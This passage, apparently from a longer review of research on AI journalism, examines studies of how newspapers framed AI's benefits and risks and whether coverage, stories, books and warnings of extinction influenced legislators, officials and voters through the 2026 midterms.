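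Businesspeople were less dominant in German coverage. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, used a partly automated method to identify the speakers in ten newspapers' articles on text-generating AI between November 2022 and April 2024. Scientists appeared nearly as often as businesspeople. The newspapers lacked independent explanation of how the technology works. Practical knowledge of how to build it was much more common, so a reader could learn what a developer had made without hearing from anyone able to judge the developer's claims.

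Counting the sources an article quotes does not show whether the reporter believed them. Kelsey Piper quoted OpenAI's statements about its exit agreements and then published contracts that contradicted them. A researcher who counted only quotations could put her article in the same category as a rewritten press release.

In a study by Vicsek and colleagues, three trained graduate students coded 208 articles. They recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. Their agreement was high on the subset used to check it. About 80 per cent of the articles quoted somebody with such a stake, a category that included university researchers describing their own inventions.

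| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are very large, but they do not prove that the sources changed the reporters' minds. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company that made the product, and one covering a wrongful arrest probably starts with the victim. Journalists also supplied criticism themselves, so 38 per cent of New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7 per cent at the Journal.

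Across the sample, 46 per cent of articles emphasised benefits and 37 per cent costs. Benefits led only because of the Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. In the other two newspapers combined, 46 per cent of articles emphasised costs and 34 per cent benefits. More than half of all articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises. Grand promises were often confined to a sentence or two linked to people in the industry. Even the Journal ran articles attacking AI hype, one of them co-written by Karen Hao.

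Nielsen's complaint therefore applies best to the choice of subjects and sources in daily news, and to product stories that quote only the people behind the product. It poorly describes how large American newspapers generally wrote about AI, at least in the year before ChatGPT. Nobody has repeated this analysis of sources and tone on a comparable sample from 2025 or 2026.

The newest counts measure attention instead. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 per cent, although Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious of the two. Sam Altman accounted for a third of the coverage of AI leaders. Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 and reported that the media had moved from presenting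 AI as a productivity tool to presenting it as strategic infrastructure. Carma measures media coverage for paying clients who want to know how visible they are, and both scandals and favourable coverage can make a company visible.

### Left- and right-leaning outlets

In 2018, Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. American coverage since then has not divided as clearly along political lines.

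The best figures come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the team behind the 27-country count. It covers the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same months, and the team gathered the articles in the same way, so the two samples probably overlap. GPT-4o found negative effects in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories. Its sorting scored 0.90 out of 1 against the researchers' own labels, compared with 0.60 in the larger study. Priorities differed by country, with social, economic and environmental risks appearing in 44.6 per cent of South African risk articles but 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones.

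The researchers took political ratings for 69 US outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated left covered social, economic and environmental risks in 36.7 per cent of their risk articles, against 25.7 per cent for outlets rated right. Outlets rated right more often covered malicious use (43.1 per cent against 36.2) and, more surprisingly, discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent against 24.9).

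The same label covered very different stories in right-leaning and left-leaning outlets, so a legislator who saw only the percentages might think the two sides wanted the same law. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training made it unfair to conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested after facial recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets feared that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

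In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 per cent of their risk articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Similarly, in the American examples, right-leaning outlets writing about unsafe AI tended to imagine mass death or the loss of human control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with crude guardrails. But outlets rated right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the pattern. Outlets rated right of centre, a separate group, gave the most attention of any group to social, economic and environmental risks, at 40.2 per cent.

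### Why the counts disagree

Studies of AI coverage disagree partly because they calculate percentages from different sets of articles. Allaham and colleagues first excluded every article that mentioned no negative effect of AI. Their figures therefore show which dangers reporters wrote about, but not whether coverage of AI was mostly negative. Most of the studies that found positive coverage looked at all AI news, including product launches, so both results can be right about the same newspaper.

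Headlines also give a darker picture than full articles probably would. Editors write headlines to attract readers, and the qualifications usually come further down. The British study that found only 13 per cent of headlines positive examined only headlines, and *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) also relied on them for its index of "AI anxiety" in European and American newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues read whole articles and found that nearly half emphasised benefits. But those articles were American and published before ChatGPT's release, so the difference cannot be due to headlines alone.

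Human coders and language models have different weaknesses. Vicsek's coders could tell when a newspaper mentioned superintelligence only to criticise the idea, as newspapers usually did. GPT-4o was told to list every negative effect an article reported, so it may well have counted some articles that raised extinction only to dismiss it. But three students could not read all 42,853 articles, and in a sample of 208, two more articles on extinction would raise its share by about one percentage point.

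### Long-form reporting

None of these researchers counted long-form reporting separately. News databases do not include books, and samples of free websites leave out much of the reporting behind paywalls. Researchers who count articles also give The New Yorker's 16,000-word article on Altman the same weight as a 300-word report on one of his speeches.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, argued in 2024 that competition discourages in-depth reporting because shallow stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers. He thought the best technology journalism tended to appear in specialist publications. If he is right, a count of widely read free news would miss much of the best work.

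The best-known investigations look different from the daily news in these samples. Piper worked from leaked contracts, and Hao went to Kenya to interview data workers. But investigations become well known because they reveal something, so the best-known ones are not a fair sample of long-form work. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* and Sebastian Mallaby's book on Demis Hassabis are also long-form, and both probably use many industry sources.

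## Whether coverage moves lawmakers and the public

Only a few researchers have tested whether news coverage of AI influences lawmakers or the public. Their results suggest that members of Congress mention AI slightly more when newspapers do, and that a vivid story gets a legislator's attention about as well as an expert briefing. Nobody seems to have measured an effect on laws. Headlines about extinction make people somewhat more worried about it, but messages about jobs and children are better at making them want to act.

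### Three years of tweets and newspaper articles

Schiff compared how much attention AI got from the public, Congress and The New York Times between January 2017 and December 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He then totaled each group's output by week.

Two weekly counts can rise together without either affecting the other, for example because interest in AI is growing everywhere. Schiff therefore used a time-series model, which predicts a count from its own history and then tests whether another count helps explain the difference between the prediction and the actual number. Suppose Congress's past tweets predict seven tweets about AI in a certain week, but Congress posts eight. If such surpluses tend to come in weeks when the Times publishes more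 about AI than usual, the model links the two.

Schiff found a modest link between Times coverage of AI and tweets about AI from Congress. When the number of Times articles rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the number typically varies, Congress as a whole posted 0.87 more tweets about AI that week. This was an increase of 13.1 per cent over his baseline of 6.66 tweets a week. However, his total of 1,477 tweets implies a higher average, about 9.4 a week, which would make the increase about 9 per cent.

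In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with 8.5 per cent more Times articles. Reporters may have been covering hearings that members were tweeting about, or both may have been reacting to the same product launch. This model compares counts within a single week, so it cannot show which rose first. Schiff's second model included all three groups at once and used the previous two weeks to predict the next. There, the Times's effect on Congress was borderline, with a range of plausible values that included zero.

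The public's effect on Congress was larger in the first model, at 22.4 per cent, and it persisted in the second. But "the public" here means people who put #AI in their tweets, many of whom were probably enthusiasts or worked in the industry. Coverage in the Times had no detectable effect on how much they tweeted, whereas news stories did increase discussion on Twitter in the experiment by King and colleagues. Perhaps people who already tweet about AI every week don't need news coverage to prompt them.

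Schiff also divided the messages by frame. When the Times published more articles that touched on innovation, Congress tweeted 18.0 per cent more about AI and innovation, a statistically significant increase. For ethics the increase was 13.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.079. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that strong about eight times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five.

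The estimate for ethics coverage is about as large as the one for AI coverage in general, though less certain, so the figures do not show that Congress responds to coverage of growth but not of harm. The frames also overlapped heavily, because an article counted towards a frame if it contained a single keyword from Schiff's list. About 90 per cent of the Times articles counted as innovation and 68 per cent as ethics, so most must have counted as both. Meanwhile, the share of Congress's AI tweets that touched on ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, so members were becoming more interested in the subject, whatever the cause.

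Schiff measured only tweets, which take a minute to post and don't require a colleague's agreement, and Walgrave and Van Aelst had already found that coverage affects politicians' words more than their legislation. The period he studied also ended almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was still a specialist subject in Washington. The effect of a newspaper article could be larger now, because more voters care about AI, or smaller, because members of Congress hear about it from many other people. None of his three frames was about extinction, and he included the Times mainly as a proxy for the national mood, not to test journalism's influence.

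### Stories in legislators' inboxes

An experiment can settle whether lawmakers respond to coverage or coverage follows lawmakers. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email about 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

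Engagement was 34 per cent higher among offices that received a story, and 28 per cent higher among those that received expert information, than in the control group. The difference is too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition, and Schiff and Schiff wrote in a later article for the London School of Economics that this was true of both parties. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws responded more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and money.

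An office counted as engaged if somebody there, who may often have been an aide, clicked a link, signed up for the webinar or attended it. The percentages are relative to the control group, so if 10 in 100 control offices had responded, a 34 per cent increase would mean about 13 in 100. The offices also received an email from an organization that wanted them to come to its event, which is different from coming across an article in a newspaper. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what campaigners can do with a published story than of how the coverage itself affects lawmakers.

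Schiff and Schiff then invited the same offices to take a survey, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff analysed the responses in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Only 129 replied, or about 2 per cent, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Of these, 73 per cent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. They answered in late 2021 and early 2022, so they cannot have got these views from the coverage that followed ChatGPT.

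The survey also asked legislators to rank seven groups, including the media, by how important it was to listen to them about AI. On ethical questions, both parties on average ranked academics and think tanks second. Legislators may sincerely believe they prefer experts, but in the email experiment just as many responded to stories as to expert information.

Jacobson and colleagues also describe a case in which a story may have helped to pass a law. In 2019 Idaho's legislature debated whether companies should have to open up the software that assesses defendants before trial. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Some members who had opposed the bill became interested, and it eventually passed unanimously. But the sponsor had dropped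 a requirement that opponents disliked, which was that the software be free of bias. And a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had been central to drafting the bill. An advocacy group told the story, not a reporter, and it was only one of several reasons for the result.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

In 2023 Carissa Véliz complained that talk of extinction distracts people from more pressing problems, a common complaint that year. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people judge large risks, quotes a Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Worries about future and present risks might compete for attention, or concern about one might make people more alert to the other.

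*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

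The extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause human extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise may have been chance. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

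In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests. They ran the third experiment with more participants, partly to check such results, and the difference disappeared.

Hoes announced the findings on Twitter, writing that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, called that wording "totally inappropriate" but accepted the result, and pointed out that any bias she had would have worked against it. This is a fair point, because a researcher who finds extinction far-fetched has no obvious reason to conclude that warnings about it don't distract people from current threats.

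The experiments address a narrower question than the one critics raised. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could be worried about both. But Senate committees have limited time for hearings and editors have limited space on the front page, so politicians could still spend their time on the wrong problem even if no reader is distracted. Participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas British ministers were exposed to months of coverage in 2023. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than in her tweet, saying that people can discuss long-term risks without necessarily becoming less alert to present ones.

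Politicians do not always treat extinction risk and more immediate harms as competing concerns. Senator Sanders's bill on data centres addressed extinction, jobs and electricity costs together.

### Which messages make people want to act

People may believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilize the public against the risks of AI.

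A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This format forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them mark everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, with weapons of mass destruction a distant third. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and extinction came last overall. Extinction was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

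Trippenbach and colleagues describe themselves as part of a community that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved to action, and admit that readers like themselves will find the result counterintuitive. The result is more believable because they are not trying to play down extinction. But the method has limits, since one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one can lower its ranking a lot. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" badly hurt the mental health theme. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than calling a senator.

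The researchers offer three explanations for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers that nobody they know has experienced. Their test cannot distinguish between these. They also consider the good objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, mobilized people with a story about mass death. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about losing control of AI should become more persuasive as people see it happen in real incidents.

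The clearest sign of journalism's influence in Trippenbach and colleagues' work is that people in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that AI could do. Most of them presumably knew those names from the news. The researchers also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only when stories about suicides became prominent in late August 2025. The Raine family sued OpenAI that same week, so the effect of the coverage can't be separated from that of the lawsuit. Still, reporting on Raine's death seems to have led more people to look up regulation than three British front pages about the end of humanity did.

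Trippenbach and colleagues asked about urgency. Their results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can raise a person's estimate of a danger without making it feel urgent.

### What officials say they read and watched

Officials occasionally say what influenced them. In the best-known example, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that President Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

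Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned. Boak and O'Brien also described months of preparation for the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. His science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, he questioned executives and civil society groups, and aides showed him that three seconds of a person's voice were enough to fake a conversation. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, a stronger claim than Reed had made. The change is easy to understand, because people are more likely to retell a story about a film than one about an advisory council.

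Vice President JD Vance's comments on "AI 2027" are closer to an example of influential writing, though "AI 2027" is a forecast, not journalism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published it with colleagues in April 2025. It describes how AI could surpass people within a few years and escape their control. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times on 15 May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Days later, Vance said on the same podcast, *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, that he had read the forecast. He treated a pause in AI development as conceivable but worried that China would carry on.

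People who feared AI disagreed about what Vance's comments meant. Some thought the forecast had failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a risk to America. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss one at all. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #117*, called the comments "remarkably good" and encouraged readers to "Write That Essay" because "[s]omeone might read it."

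Someone evidently did, but policy did not change, so Kokotajlo's forecast does not meet the fourth test. In February Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the administration's AI Action Plan, published two months after the interview, as an example of policy that favours speed over reducing risk. The forecast may still have changed what Vance thinks about in private.

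An official who says he has read something may have seen only parts of it or a summary. When Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical warning about AI in May 2026, Vance said that "what I read of it sounds very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). A longer extract from the NBC News interview, posted on the blog intuitivefred888 (2026), shows that he had looked at "bits and pieces" and at summaries. This is probably typical of busy officials. A book or a long investigation is likely to reach them as a page from an aide, in which case the aide's choice of what to include may matter as much as the reporting.

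There are other reasons to be careful with such remarks. Politicians like to seem well read, and it is polite to praise something the interviewer has just discussed. They are also more likely to remember a film than a memo. An official who dislikes the press has reason not to mention the article that started an inquiry. A citation attached to a specific act is much better evidence. Mark Meador of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, cited Jeff Horwitz's reporting on Meta in the document explaining his vote for a study of chatbots.

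### Books

No study seems to have measured the effect of any book about AI on its readers' opinions or on policy. This is a serious gap, because *Genius Makers*, *Empire of AI*, *The Optimist* and *The Infinity Machine* took years of work, and reviewers called two of them essential or required reading for people in power.

The closest evidence is a remark in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which is based on interviews with experts. One of them, from the arts and humanities, said that Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books on advanced AI contain "wonderful stories", which make its dangers "a very easy thing to talk about". The expert added that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. A book could plausibly matter in this way, by giving people examples to use in conversation long after they have forgotten the argument. But this is one person's impression, and Tegmark and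 Bostrom were making a case, not reporting on companies.

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that a message as stark as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would get attention and then make most people defensive. The researchers did not test the book itself, and its 300 pages of argument might affect readers differently from the title alone.

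A book's influence is hard to measure because people choose what they read. Someone who buys Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* probably distrusted OpenAI already, so a survey of its readers would find plenty of distrust even if the book had changed no one's mind. A researcher could avoid this problem by sending copies to a randomly chosen half of US state legislators and comparing the bills that each half sponsored over the next two years. Schiff and Schiff have shown that legislators' offices will take part in a similar experiment. Many of the copies would go unread, but that would also be useful to know.

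### Voters and the 2026 midterms

Politicians can leave an issue to lobbyists and experts if few voters care about it, and for years AI was such an issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier polls and notes that Americans were consistently more concerned than excited about AI, although many said they were equally concerned and excited when pollsters offered that answer. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

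People who rank AI low may therefore still care a lot about what it does. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as one part of a system that is already making their lives less secure. A pollster who asks only about "AI" will find a minor issue and may miss major concerns about its effects on work, children or electricity bills.

AI data centres had become one such issue by the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having one built in their community. This helped the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, because most opponents of data centres voted Democratic.

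Data centres were not the most important issue, and people who opposed them did not necessarily vote on that basis. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. Democrats who opposed data centres may likewise have voted for their party for other reasons. The exit polls show that candidates could hardly have lost votes by criticizing data centres, but not how many votes they gained by doing so.

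The groups that spent the most on AI policy seem to have doubted that voters would choose a candidate over the issue. Curi (2026) reported on election day, in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, that two rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, had put more than $50 million into nearly 50 races. Their television and online advertisements mostly avoided AI. These groups can afford to test their messages, so this suggests that AI was not an effective campaign subject, though they may only have concluded that other attacks worked better.

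Some candidates and smaller groups took the opposite approach. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. He also wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, which meant he combined the best-performing theme in the message test with the worst. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, advertised against candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. According to Curi, one question was whether the next Congress would have a more vocal bloc favouring stronger safeguards.

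In its post-election analysis, Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature. Transformer's main funder worries about advanced AI, so readers might want to compare the outlet's forecast about legislation with other sources.
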